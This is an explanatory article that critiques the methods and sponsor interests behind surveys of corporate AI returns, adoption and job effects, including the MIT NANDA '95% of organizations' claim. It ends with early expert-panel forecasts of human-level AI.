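To see how much this could matter, suppose 100 companies each spend $1 million on an AI project. As a rough guide to how many might succeed, Interface's *Enterprise AI accelerates across Europe and Middle East with agentic AI boom* (2026) reports a study for the computer maker Lenovo, with research by the firm IDC, in which 46% of AI trial projects had reached production. If 46 of the 100 companies succeed and get back $3.4 million each, and the other 54 get nothing, the total return on the $100 million spent is $156 million, an ROI of 56%.

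But failed trials usually cost less than finished projects. One consultant Forrester interviewed for the AWS study recommended dropping bad ideas fast, sometimes within an hour. If the 54 failures cost $200,000 each, the overall ROI is 175%.

Returns may also vary among the successes, and AWS had good reason to put forward its happiest customers. If only 10 of the 46 got back $3.4 million and the other 36 got back $1.5 million, interviews with those 10 would still give an ROI of 240%.

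| ROI across all 100 companies | Failures cost $1 million each | Failures cost $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 successes return $3.4 million | 56% | 175% |
| Ten return $3.4 million, 36 return $1.5 million | −12% | 55% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how satisfied customers can accurately report a 240% return while the average company that tries the product loses money. AWS quotes one of its own directors as saying that many customers "aren't yet seeing the full return" on their spending on technology.

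Forrester's other research from the same period is much gloomier. *Predictions 2026* reports that only 15% of AI decision-makers had seen AI raise their organization's EBITDA, a common measure of operating profit, in the past year. In a press release from the same month as the AWS study, Forrester (2025) described a widening gap between "inflated vendor promises" and the value companies were getting.

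The two results conflict less than they seem to. The composite would make about $120 million a year in operating profit, and its first-year net gain from AI is $3.6 million, or 3% of that profit. Normal variation in profit could easily hide a change that small, so a company could earn a 240% return on its AI spending while its managers saw no rise in overall profit. The 15% figure also covers companies whose projects had failed or barely begun.

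### Forrester's defence

Forrester discloses how it produces these studies. In the AWS study, it states that AWS commissioned the work, supplied the interviewees' names and gave feedback on the draft. It also states that it kept editorial control and doesn't accept changes that contradict its findings. Forrester "makes no assumptions" about the ROI other organizations will get, and urges readers to put their own estimates into the model. It requires sponsors to call the work a commissioned study whenever they cite it.

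Forrester's *Five Tips For Justifying Your Business Case* warns buyers not to judge a product by its ROI alone or compare one TEI study with another. It also says that the consultants' assumptions have become more conservative over the years, so the studies now report lower returns.

Much of this defence is fair. A buyer can rework the model, which nobody can do with Amazon's adoption figures. But Forrester's editorial control covers only how it uses the interviews. If AWS supplies 11 satisfied customers, an accurate report will still show that they are satisfied. And a buyer who follows the advice to use their own estimates still needs to know how likely the project is to fail, which they can't learn from the study.

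### IDC's survey for Microsoft

IDC has used larger surveys to study the returns on AI for Microsoft since 2023, when it surveyed over 2,000 business leaders, according to Microsoft's *New study validates the business value and opportunity of AI* (2023). For the 2025 edition, Lange and Schubmehl's *What every company can learn from Frontier firms leading the AI revolution* (2025) reports on more than 4,000 people in 16 countries. All of them worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees and were responsible for decisions about generative AI, whether or not their organization used it yet.

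The 2,688 respondents whose organizations did use it estimated an average return of 2.8X per dollar spent. It isn't clear whether a return of "1X" means getting the dollar back or doubling it. Forrester's formula gives an ROI of 180% on the first reading and 280% on the second. The 240% from AWS's customers falls between the two.

The large sample removed nearly all the random error, leaving a margin of error of only about 0.05 on the 2.8. As far as the published method shows, the sponsor also didn't pick the respondents one by one. But they were estimating the success of spending they were responsible for. Only 2% answered "No ROI", and the published answers have no category for a partial loss, such as getting back 50 cents on the dollar.

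A year earlier the average had been 3.7. Lange and Schubmehl report the fall openly, though under a heading that describes returns as having reached a plateau. They attribute the fall partly to the 2024 survey's focus on traditional AI, which needs less upfront investment. But Microsoft's *IDC’s 2024 AI opportunity study* (2024) had presented the 3.7 as the return on generative AI. If this explanation is right, Microsoft attributed the 2024 figure to the wrong technology.

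Microsoft's *Bridging the AI divide* (2025) announced that the most advanced users, which it calls Frontier Firms, reported returns three times higher than slow adopters. IDC's report gives the figures as 2.84 and 0.84, respectively. But 98% of Frontier Firms used generative AI, compared with 31% of slow adopters, and an organization that doesn't use it can't earn a return from it.

If IDC counted non-users as zero, the slow adopters that did use generative AI had an average return of about 2.7 (0.84 ÷ 0.31), against 2.9 for Frontier Firms, which would remove almost all of the gap. Lange and Schubmehl don't explain the calculation, but their other figures suggest that IDC did count non-users as zero. If the 0.84 covered only users, the middle group would need an average of about 3.5 to bring the overall figure to 2.8, which would put it well ahead of the Frontier Firms.

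### Salesforce's survey of 487 executives

Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, paid for a YouGov survey about priorities rather than returns. *ANZ C-suite perspectives on agentic AI* (2025) covers 487 executives, directors and owners of businesses with at least 250 employees in Australia and New Zealand. YouGov designed the questionnaire "in consultation with Salesforce".

The survey found that 99% of respondents considered AI important to their business's success over the next three years. Four of the five answer options counted as "important". One of them was "slightly important", for businesses that had AI on the agenda as a low priority, and 4% chose it. A stricter count would include only the 79% who placed AI among their top three priorities.

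In response to another question, 96% of respondents agreed that "integrating agentic AI is a priority" for their success in the next 12 months. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. But some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and respondents could agree with this one without ranking agentic AI against anything else.

The answers about actual use also look too high. In January 2025, 38% said their organization had "fully implemented" agentic AI and another 45% said they were testing it. Yet 98% said they were currently enabling their teams to use it, so at least 15% were enabling teams to use a technology their organization hadn't begun to test. That is possible, because training and written guidelines counted as enabling. But in IDC's survey that August, only 37% of respondents used agentic AI at all, and Lange and Schubmehl describe most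 such systems as still being piloted or tested.

Surveying 4,870 executives instead of 487 would have cut the maximum margin of error from about 4.4 percentage points to 1.4, but answers of "slightly important" would still have counted towards the 99%.

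## McKinsey's yearly survey of executives on AI

McKinsey, a management consultancy, sells advice about using AI. It has surveyed managers on the subject since 2017 and publishes the results itself, so it has no outside client to please. It repeats some questions each year, so readers can compare what respondents expected with what they later reported.

The latest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), is from August 2026. Over five weeks that spring, 1,719 people in 97 countries answered the survey online, 552 of whom had also answered in 2025. Thirty-six percent of respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. The sample includes staff at all levels, but about 72% of those who use AI in their own jobs were senior managers or above.

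### Who answers

McKinsey doesn't say in its published method how it found these people or how many it invited. It may have drawn them from its Global Survey Panel, which McKinsey says has more than 33,000 members. If it had invited the whole panel, the response rate would have been about 5%.

Executives and professionals apply to join the panel, and the research firm Savanta runs the recruitment questionnaire. Instead of cash, McKinsey offers members early results, invitations to its webcasts and access to a private LinkedIn group. These rewards probably keep out people who click through surveys for money, but they appeal most to managers who already value McKinsey's views. The panel's surveys are only in English.

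McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, "to adjust for differences in response rates". This stops a small country with many respondents from dominating the result. It doesn't correct the result if the managers most interested in AI are the most likely to answer within each country. The weights hardly affect the headline figure. Of the 1,719 respondents, 1,521 (88.5%) said their organization regularly used AI, and the weighted figure is 89%.

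The 89% is the last point on a chart in the report that starts in 2017 and showed 47% in 2018. According to a footnote, the definition of "use" has changed over that time. In 2018 and 2019 it meant building at least one AI capability into a process or product. From 2020 it meant that the organization had adopted AI in at least one business function, such as marketing, and since 2025 it has meant regular use in at least one function. The figure fell from 58% to 50% with the 2020 change and rose from 78% to 88% with the 2025 change, so neither step is reliable evidence of a change in behaviour. The rise from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024, the steepest since 2020, came under a single definition, so a change in definition can't explain it.

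### Counting firms and counting workers

The US Census Bureau's survey puts AI use at 18% of American firms. One common explanation for such gaps is that some surveys weight every firm equally, while others weight each firm by its number of workers. For example, if only the largest of ten firms uses AI, and it has 210 workers while the other nine have 10 each, the firm-weighted figure is 10% and the employment-weighted figure is 70%.

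The difference matters in the United States because firms with at least 250 workers make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workforce. Allen (2026) reports in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 78% of the workforce was at firms that had.

The 18% and 78% figures come from different surveys, so weighting alone does not explain the gap between them. The 18% comes from the Census Bureau, and the 78% from a panel of senior executives run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. A footnote in Allen's note gives the panel's result as 69.4% when every firm counts equally, so weighting added only about 9 points. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighting raises the Census figure by 14 points, from 18% to 32%.

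| Who is counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms, counted equally (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employment (Census Bureau) | 32% |
| US firms with 250 or more workers (Census Bureau) | 37% |
| Firms on the Atlanta Fed's panel, counted equally | 69% |
| Firms on the Atlanta Fed's panel, weighted by employment | 78% |
| McKinsey's respondents, weighted by national GDP | 89% |

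Allen thinks the gap exists mainly because the surveys sample and count firms differently. Large firms use AI more, and they make up 27% of the Atlanta Fed's sample but only 2% of the Census Bureau's. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts Census figures on AI use by firm size up to October 2026, when use ranged from about 21% to 41%. If the Atlanta Fed's firms used AI at those rates, its unweighted result would be about 30%. The actual result was 69%, so roughly 40 points must come from something other than the mix of firm sizes.

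One possible explanation is that the surveys ask different questions. The Atlanta Fed had executives tick items on a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning, while the Census Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question about the past two weeks. The bureau had already broadened that question in November 2025. The respondents also differ. Allen suggests senior leaders may now feel pressure to say their firm uses AI because it makes the firm look efficient.

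McKinsey's 89% is 71 points above the Census Bureau's 18%. Weighting by employment accounts for 14 of those points. McKinsey doesn't weight by employment, but its many respondents from billion-dollar companies also raise its figure. Company size can't explain much more of the gap. Bonney and colleagues find that use reaches 50–60% among very large firms in the information, professional services and finance sectors, so even a sample of only those firms would fall about 30 points short of McKinsey's figure.

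But the Atlanta Fed, which has no AI advice to sell, also surveyed executives and got 78%, 11 points below McKinsey's 89%. Some of that gap could be due to timing, since the Atlanta Fed's survey was six months earlier. On a similar British panel, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in about nine months. At the same pace, the American figure would have reached about 85% by the time of McKinsey's survey. That would leave only about 4 points for McKinsey's recruitment or commercial interest to explain, though the comparison is rough because McKinsey's respondents come from 97 countries and the Atlanta Fed's from one. The 89% is plausible as an estimate of what managers at fairly large companies say, but it is far too high as an estimate of the share of businesses using AI.

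The Census figure could also be wrong, though the bureau at least publishes its response rate. That rate was about 10% for the AI supplement, with some 117,000 businesses answering, according to Bonney and colleagues. If AI users were half as likely as other firms to reply, the true rate of AI use would be about 30%.

### Did the expected job cuts happen?

In 2025 McKinsey asked respondents at organizations that used AI how AI would change their total number of employees over the next year. In 2026 it asked how AI had changed that number and what change respondents expected next.

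| Effect of AI on total headcount | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

With more than 1,500 answers each year, chance can't explain the gap between the 32% who expected cuts and the 14% who later reported them. If the two samples represent the same organizations, at least 18 of the 32 percentage points were wrong predictions, even if everyone who reported a cut had predicted it. Respondents also expected more increases than they later reported, so part of their mistake was to expect too much change in both directions.

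The test is slightly unfair to them. Only 10 or 11 months separated the surveys, so some planned cuts may have come later. The smallest decrease respondents could choose was 3–10%, so a company that had cut 2% of its jobs would presumably count as having made "little or no change". Most of the 2026 respondents hadn't answered the earlier survey. McKinsey says that the 552 people who answered both showed the same pattern, but it hasn't published their answers separately, so readers can't tell how many of those who predicted a cut later reported one.

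Even the 14% looks high next to official data. When the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Doubling the 2.0% to allow for McKinsey's longer period gives 4%, still less than a third of 14%. Company size doesn't explain much of the gap, since the Census answers were similar for small and large firms, and weighting by employment gave essentially the same result. McKinsey's respondents may work at companies where AI has had more effect, or they may be more willing to attribute cuts to AI when there were several causes.

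On the other hand, managers could miss job losses that happen through slower hiring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish payroll records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms was 11% lower, relative to its earlier path, than at other firms. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which had hired less rather than laid people off. A manager who has dismissed nobody might sincerely report no change. However, the Danish result relies on an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and early adopters may differ from other firms in ways the comparison doesn't account for.

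If the 39% who now expect a cut are right as often as the 32% were, about 17% will report one in 2027. This estimate relies on only one year of results, and the technology is changing fast, but it is still a better starting point than assuming that 39% will report a cut.

Firms have done better at predicting their own use of AI. In early 2025 about 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI six months later, and according to Allen, roughly that share were using it by the middle of the year. Buying a subscription is largely up to the firm, but whether the software then replaces any workers also depends on how well it works, how much business the firm has and who decides to leave.

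### The same gap without a commercial sponsor

McKinsey's survey may attract people who believe the claims made for AI, and a neutral survey would then find a smaller gap between expectations and results. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison in *Firm Data on AI*. Working with central banks and universities, they put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The American panel is the Atlanta Fed's. A British research council, a foundation and a Stanford University programme paid for the work.

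Recruitment was much stricter than an online sign-up. In the United States and Britain, staff telephoned executives to confirm their position and company before adding them to the panel. Respondents are unpaid, which Yotzov and colleagues regard as an advantage because paid online surveys of senior people can attract impostors, up to 80% by one estimate they cite.

More than 90% of the executives said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said the same of productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. Yet on average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a 2.3% rise in productivity and a 1.2% cut in jobs.

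These averages are approximate because the executives chose from five answers, ranging from a large negative effect to a large positive one. Yotzov and colleagues then counted each "small" effect (under 5%) as 2.5% and each "large" one (over 5%) as 7.5%. If they had counted a large effect as 15%, the expected productivity gain would have been more than 2%. The percentage of executives who gave each answer doesn't depend on these values. Of those surveyed, 26% expected AI to reduce employment at their firm, although fewer than 10% had seen it change employment in either direction.

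Executives on a carefully recruited panel, with no consultancy involved, also say that little has happened and expect much more soon. They may be right, since new technologies often take years to pay off and these forecasts run to the end of 2028. The comparison weakens the idea that McKinsey's sponsorship creates the gap between reported results and expectations. Executives approve the spending on AI, hear sales presentations and have to explain their plans to owners, whoever runs the survey.

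About 3,000 American employees answered the same questions in December 2025. They expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected a 1.2% fall. Employees also expected AI to raise productivity by 0.9%, less than half the gain executives expected. Neither group is a neutral judge. Employees may not know about planned cuts, or may prefer not to think about them, and executives may overrate savings they have seen only in a budget.

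Answers also differ by seniority within McKinsey's sample. Among respondents who use AI at work, 47% of middle managers and junior staff reported at least one strain from it, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. About three-quarters or more at every level said AI had made them more productive, so the groups differ mostly in how much strain they report.

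Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found that executives can also overrate what AI has already achieved. Nearly 750 finance executives, surveyed by Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks, said on average that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. The survey also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment. Productivity gains calculated from those answers were only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in other sectors. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind real improvements. Executives may also have a better impression of AI than their own figures support.

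Yotzov and colleagues compare executives' past forecasts of sales and employment growth with the results a year later, and describe the forecasts as accurate. The forecasts are informative, but the slopes in the charts are just under 0.5, which means that when one executive expected growth 10 points higher than another did, the actual difference was about 5 points on average. Careless answers would also flatten the slope, so over-prediction doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, halving the differences between forecasts would have brought the forecasts closer to the results. In McKinsey's headcount test, the reported share was also a little under half of the expected one.

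### Flat profits and the market for advice

Dan Tinkoff and Lieven Van der Veken, who co-wrote the report, lead QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business, and would seem to benefit from publishing impressive returns. Yet only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6% were "high performers", meaning they credited AI with at least 5% of profit and described its value as significant. That share was also flat, although the share of organizations using AI widely had risen from 38% to 44%.

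This can be read as candour, since a company willing to distort its results would be unlikely to publish two years without progress. McKinsey also drew attention to its respondents' failed predictions in a separate chart, *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. As a consultancy that helps clients reorganize, it could have led with the 39% who expect job cuts next. Its commentary also acknowledges that more companies now want to build AI tools themselves, whereas many leaders once assumed they needed an outside partner.

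The other reading is that disappointing profits can be good for a consultancy. Companies would have little reason to buy advice on AI if it raised profits without help, or if it never raised them. McKinsey's survey found the most useful result for a consultancy, which is that nearly all companies have AI, few profit from it, and those few are managed differently. Tinkoff's commentary says the opportunity lies in the "end-to-end reimagining of workflows", which is the kind of work consultants do. Amazon, by contrast, gains from reports that its customers are already making money from AI.

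Both readings can be true, because McKinsey can report its data honestly and still choose what to emphasize. The flat profit figures also agree in direction with *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), an independent review by Federal Reserve staff, which concludes that AI's effects on jobs and productivity so far appear small. But 37% is modest only compared with the figures AI sellers publish. Forrester found that 15% of AI decision-makers had seen a rise in a similar measure of profit, and in *Firm Data on AI* only about one executive in nine reported any effect on productivity. The questions differ, since AI can raise profit by cutting costs without raising sales per employee, but McKinsey's figure could still be too high even though it has stayed flat.

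The advice drawn from the high performers deserves more suspicion. Only 92 respondents were in this group, so its percentages have a margin of error of about 10 points. Nearly three-quarters of them said they had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but each respondent reported both the redesign and the profit, and an enthusiast may exaggerate both.

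Even if redesigning workflows had no effect on profit, enthusiasm for AI alone could make high performers twice as likely as other respondents to report a redesign. Suppose a fifth of respondents are enthusiasts, of whom 75% say they have redesigned their workflows and, independently, 20% report large profits from AI. Among everyone else, the shares are 20% and 2%. About 6% of the sample will then count as high performers, as in McKinsey's survey, and 59% of them will report a redesign, compared with 29% of the rest.

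A fairer test would follow companies that redesigned their workflows and similar ones that didn't, and compare the profits reported in their accounts. McKinsey could start by checking whether, among its 552 repeat respondents, those who reported a redesign in 2025 were more likely to report higher profits in 2026.

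## The MIT report that 95% of organizations got no return from AI

A consultancy can gain from disappointing results, and so can people who are working on the next kind of AI. In the summer of 2025, four such people published *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), the source of the best-known gloomy figure about AI and profits. The report said that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI, but that "95% of organizations are getting zero return".

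The report carries the name of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and comes from NANDA, a project that began at MIT's Media Lab and develops protocols, or shared technical rules, for networks of AI agents. Between January and June 2025, the team interviewed people from 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. The report doesn't name the conferences or explain how the team chose the organizations, and nothing in it suggests random sampling.

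### Where the 95% comes from

Challapally and colleagues never show how they calculated the 95%. That figure and its counterpart, 5%, appear in several forms that measure different things.

| Figure | Share of what | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Organizations | Getting "zero return" |
| 5% | Integrated AI pilots | "Extracting millions in value" |
| 5% | Custom AI tools for companies | Reaching production |
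| 5% | Companies with over $100 million in revenue | Having AI tools in their workflows at scale |
| 5% | Organizations | Successfully implementing an AI tool for a specific task |

The 95% figure most likely comes from a chart about tools for specific tasks, such as analysing contracts. The chart shows that 60% of organizations had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The remaining 95% consists of the 80% that had not run a pilot and the 15% that had run one without success so far. Of the organizations that ran a pilot, 25% succeeded.

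Challapally and colleagues use this second method for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Half of the organizations had piloted one and 40% had successfully implemented one, which the report gives as a success rate of about 83% (the rounded figures give 80%). The same method would give a 25% success rate for the specialized tools, but the report calls the result for those tools a "95% failure rate".

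The chatbots' success is also hard to reconcile with "zero return". Challapally and colleagues set it aside because chatbots mostly make individuals more productive and don't raise the company's profit. Yet they also write that employees' private use of such tools "often delivers better ROI than formal initiatives".

The report has two definitions of success. According to a note under the chart, a specialized tool succeeded if users or executives had remarked on its "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. According to the appendix, success meant deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and the team measured returns six months after the pilot. The first definition requires a large effect but very little proof, since a remark is enough. Under either definition, a tool could earn a small profit and still not count as a success.

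The interviewers did ask executives whether they had seen a measurable return from any generative AI, but the report doesn't include the answers, which could have settled the matter. The omission made Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, "deeply suspicious". In a LinkedIn post, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, Werbach (2025) called on NANDA to release the full data or retract the report. The two MIT authors, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari, later did not answer written questions about the research. In December 2025, MIT's media office described the report as unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work in which MIT investigators had taken part.

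### Three successes in 52

The chart's numbers come from individual interviews, so the 5% probably represents two or three of the 52 organizations. Three out of 52 is 5.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 16%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the share of organizations without a success could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

The success rate among organizations that tried is even less certain. If 20% of the 52 organizations ran a pilot, that is about ten, and three successes among them give a confidence interval of 11% to 60%. If the team also counted the 153 conference answers, the overall 5% would represent about ten organizations out of 205, and the interval around that figure would narrow to between 3% and 9%. The report doesn't say whether the team counted those answers.

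These intervals don't allow for bias in who took part, and the direction of any such bias is unclear. Conference audiences probably include many AI enthusiasts. Challapally and colleagues warn that organizations willing to discuss their difficulties could be either more experimental or more cautious than others. By the odds formula, the true share of successful organizations would be 3% if they were twice as likely as others to take part, and 11% if they were half as likely. Both figures fall within the interval for chance alone. Bias mattered far more than sample size in the Facebook vaccine survey, but with only 52 interviews here, the small sample is at least as big a problem as bias.

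Early readers had the wrong sample sizes for this calculation. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), the *Fortune* article that made the 95% famous, gave the sample as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) repeated both figures in the same magazine three days later. The source of these figures is unclear, though Estrada had interviewed Aditya Challapally, the MIT report's lead author. Challapally said that companies were often hesitant to share their failure rates, which would make the report's results too optimistic.

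### What NANDA would gain

Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, describe the index NANDA is building, which would let AI agents find one another on the internet and check one another's identity. *The GenAI Divide* concludes that present AI tools fail in companies because they don't remember, adapt or improve. It recommends agents with lasting memory, and says that frameworks "like NANDA" will help decide which suppliers succeed. It urges companies to hurry, saying that many will commit to a supplier within about 18 months. Chari is both an author of the report and the only reviewer it names.

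The evidence for this diagnosis is mixed. When the team asked people to rate the obstacles to wider use, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first. One lawyer preferred ChatGPT to a contract tool that had cost her firm $50,000, although she complained that ChatGPT didn't remember her clients' preferences either. Poor memory may well have stopped her from using either tool for her most sensitive work, but it can't explain why she preferred ChatGPT.

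The report also advises companies to buy AI tools from outside partners. It says such partnerships reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools companies built themselves. (Both *Fortune* articles reported this as "one-third as often", but the figures mean half as often.) Any mixture of the two would have a success rate between 33% and 67%, well above both 5% and 25%. Perhaps far more tools reached deployment than had a marked effect.

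The two percentages could also be shares of all successful deployments rather than success rates. A chart in the report labels them "% of Deployments", and they add up to about 100%, as shares of a total would. If there were three successful deployments, two bought and one built, the shares would be 67% and 33%. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that they lack precise data on how many projects of each kind companies had started, which is needed to calculate a success rate. They say that companies had tried building far more often than buying. If so, buying might have done even better than the report claims, but the evidence would come from very few projects.

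The report has no conflict-of-interest statement. In 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026), Rob Wiblin points out that all four authors were working on AI agents: two at MIT, one at Microsoft and one at a start-up. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the question, since it encourages people to work on the dangers of advanced AI and would lose some of its audience if AI were a disappointment. Wiblin goes too far in the other direction when he says that a quarter of the custom projects rapidly turned a profit, because under the chart's definition a remark about higher productivity would have been enough for a project to be counted.

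Kahn agrees that NANDA might have an incentive to suggest that current methods don't work, but saw "no indication" that this had skewed the results. That is weak reassurance, because outsiders could hardly find such an indication without the data. The report itself contains better evidence of good faith. It warns that organizations that buy their tools may differ in other ways from those that build them, and one of its tables lists Copilot, a product of the lead author's employer, among the tools with poor memory. Werbach guesses that the authors were doing their best without fully appreciating the standards of academic research.

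### No measured return yet

The accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries in the autumn of 2025. According to *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (PwC, 2026), 12% said that AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, 33% reported one of these benefits and 56% neither. So about 44% saw some financial benefit, nearly nine times NANDA's 5%. PwC asked about every kind of AI, and did so several months later than NANDA, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap.

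However, 44% overestimates the share of companies that had made money from AI. A company that spends $2 million on AI and gains $1 million in revenue has higher revenue but has lost money on AI. In the same survey, 22% of chief executives said AI had increased their costs.

The British government's survey from early 2025 is closer in time. It found that 16% of businesses were using AI and that 12% of those had higher revenue. If non-users count as failures, as they do in NANDA's 95%, then 98% of British businesses had gained no revenue from AI. That figure is correct, but it is weak evidence of whether AI works, since most of those businesses hadn't tried it.

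Surveys by AI companies give much higher figures. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a survey of over 500 technical leaders, 80% of organizations reported a measurable return. Anthropic sells AI models and wants companies to adopt agents. NANDA also wants companies to adopt agents and builds partly on a protocol that Anthropic created, yet it published a figure of 5%. Both figures can be used to argue for buying agents, the low one because it suggests that today's tools fall short and the high one because it suggests that agents work.

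*Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) argues that the 95% figure can't be right because the research firm Futuriom has collected more than 130 cases of companies that gained from AI. But 130 successes are compatible with a 95% failure rate if at least 2,600 companies tried AI. Raynovich acknowledges that the collection is biased, since Futuriom was looking for successes.

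The claim that 95% of organizations got nothing therefore lacks support and is probably false, though most organizations probably had no measurable profit from generative AI by mid-2025. More than half of the chief executives PwC surveyed later that year still reported no benefit, and 89% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI*, who had no AI to sell, reported no effect on productivity over three years.

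A project with no measured return may not have failed. If a company spends $600,000 on an AI tool that then saves it $50,000 a month, it recovers half its money after six months, breaks even after a year, and has an ROI of 200% after three years. A survey at six months would find no return. In NANDA's own interviews, large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so a pilot that began in late 2024 would often have been unfinished when the research ended. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that six months may be too short and that they may have understated success.

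Some gains are also never quantified. A procurement executive at a drug company asked the interviewers how to quantify the value of a tool that helps a team work faster but doesn't directly raise revenue or cut measurable costs.

On the other hand, "not yet" can be an excuse. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of more than 3,200 leaders involved in their companies' AI work, says that "the greatest gains still lie ahead". No survey of present returns could refute that, and Deloitte sells advice on how to achieve those gains. A company that has shelved its AI tool and one whose tool is about to pay off would both report no return so far. The difference should become clear over time, but the share of McKinsey's respondents who credited AI with any profit was still 37% a year later.

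### How the number spread

Estrada's article of 18 August 2025 was headlined with the claim that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing, and *Forbes* and *Inc.* ran similar headlines. In the report's own chart, 15% of organizations had a pilot that had not succeeded. Few readers could check this, because the project's website offered a form instead of the report. Werbach filled in the form, received nothing, and eventually found a copy of the report attached to someone else's LinkedIn post.

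The day after the article, the Nasdaq share index fell by 1.5% and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 3.5%, according to UBS's client note *What tech pressure says about the AI trade*. Fortune (2025) wrote that the MIT report seemed to have partly caused the sell-off. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just suggested that investors might be in a bubble, so nobody can tell how much the report contributed. Kahn thought that investors were looking for reasons to sell. Earlier surveys had found results almost as poor without any such effect. In one from 2023, the consultancy Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production.

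The claim changed as people repeated it. UBS told clients that 95% of "corporations polled" had reported no measurable return, but the report gives no such poll result. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025), an article about the report's weaknesses, said that 95% of pilots failed to reach production.

In its January 2026 survey report, PwC (2026) wrote of "mounting evidence" that isolated AI projects often don't deliver measurable value, and linked to *The GenAI Divide*. The chief executives' answers to PwC's survey are separate evidence, but counting PwC's commentary as independent support for the 95% would count NANDA's report twice.

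## Small expert panels on when human-level AI will arrive

Readers can check a claim about AI's returns against company accounts a few years later, but a forecast of when machines will match people at most kinds of work may take decades to check. Until then, readers have little to judge the forecast by except who made it. For years, many of these forecasts came from small groups of people who had met at a conference.

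### Twenty-one people in Washington

For *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people in March 2009 at a conference in Washington, DC, on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI with the broad abilities of a person rather than skill at one task. A magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), reports that eleven of the 21 worked or studied at universities, including six PhD students, and that all but four of the 21 were doing AI research. The response rate is unknown.

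One question was when AI would pass the Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to seem human. The median answers were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, according to the *AGI-09 Survey* by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI. The project warns that people at such a conference are probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about the date.

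A poll at another conference gives some idea of how much the results depended on who attended. In 2006, the organizers of AI@50, held at Dartmouth College, asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Few of the academics there worked on AGI. Of the 123 who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen. Simulating all of human intelligence is harder than passing the Turing test, which explains part of the difference. Still, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the two polls agreed "in broad terms", which is hard to accept when 82% of the AI@50 respondents gave one of those two answers.

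Most of the Washington panel doubted that an extra $100 billion a year for AGI research would bring the dates forward by much. (A typing error changed the figure to $1 billion on some of the questionnaires.) Goertzel and colleagues point out that the panel members were the people who would have received the money, so their doubts were probably sincere.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. They invited attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most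 cited living authors in the field.

| Group | Invited | Answered | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
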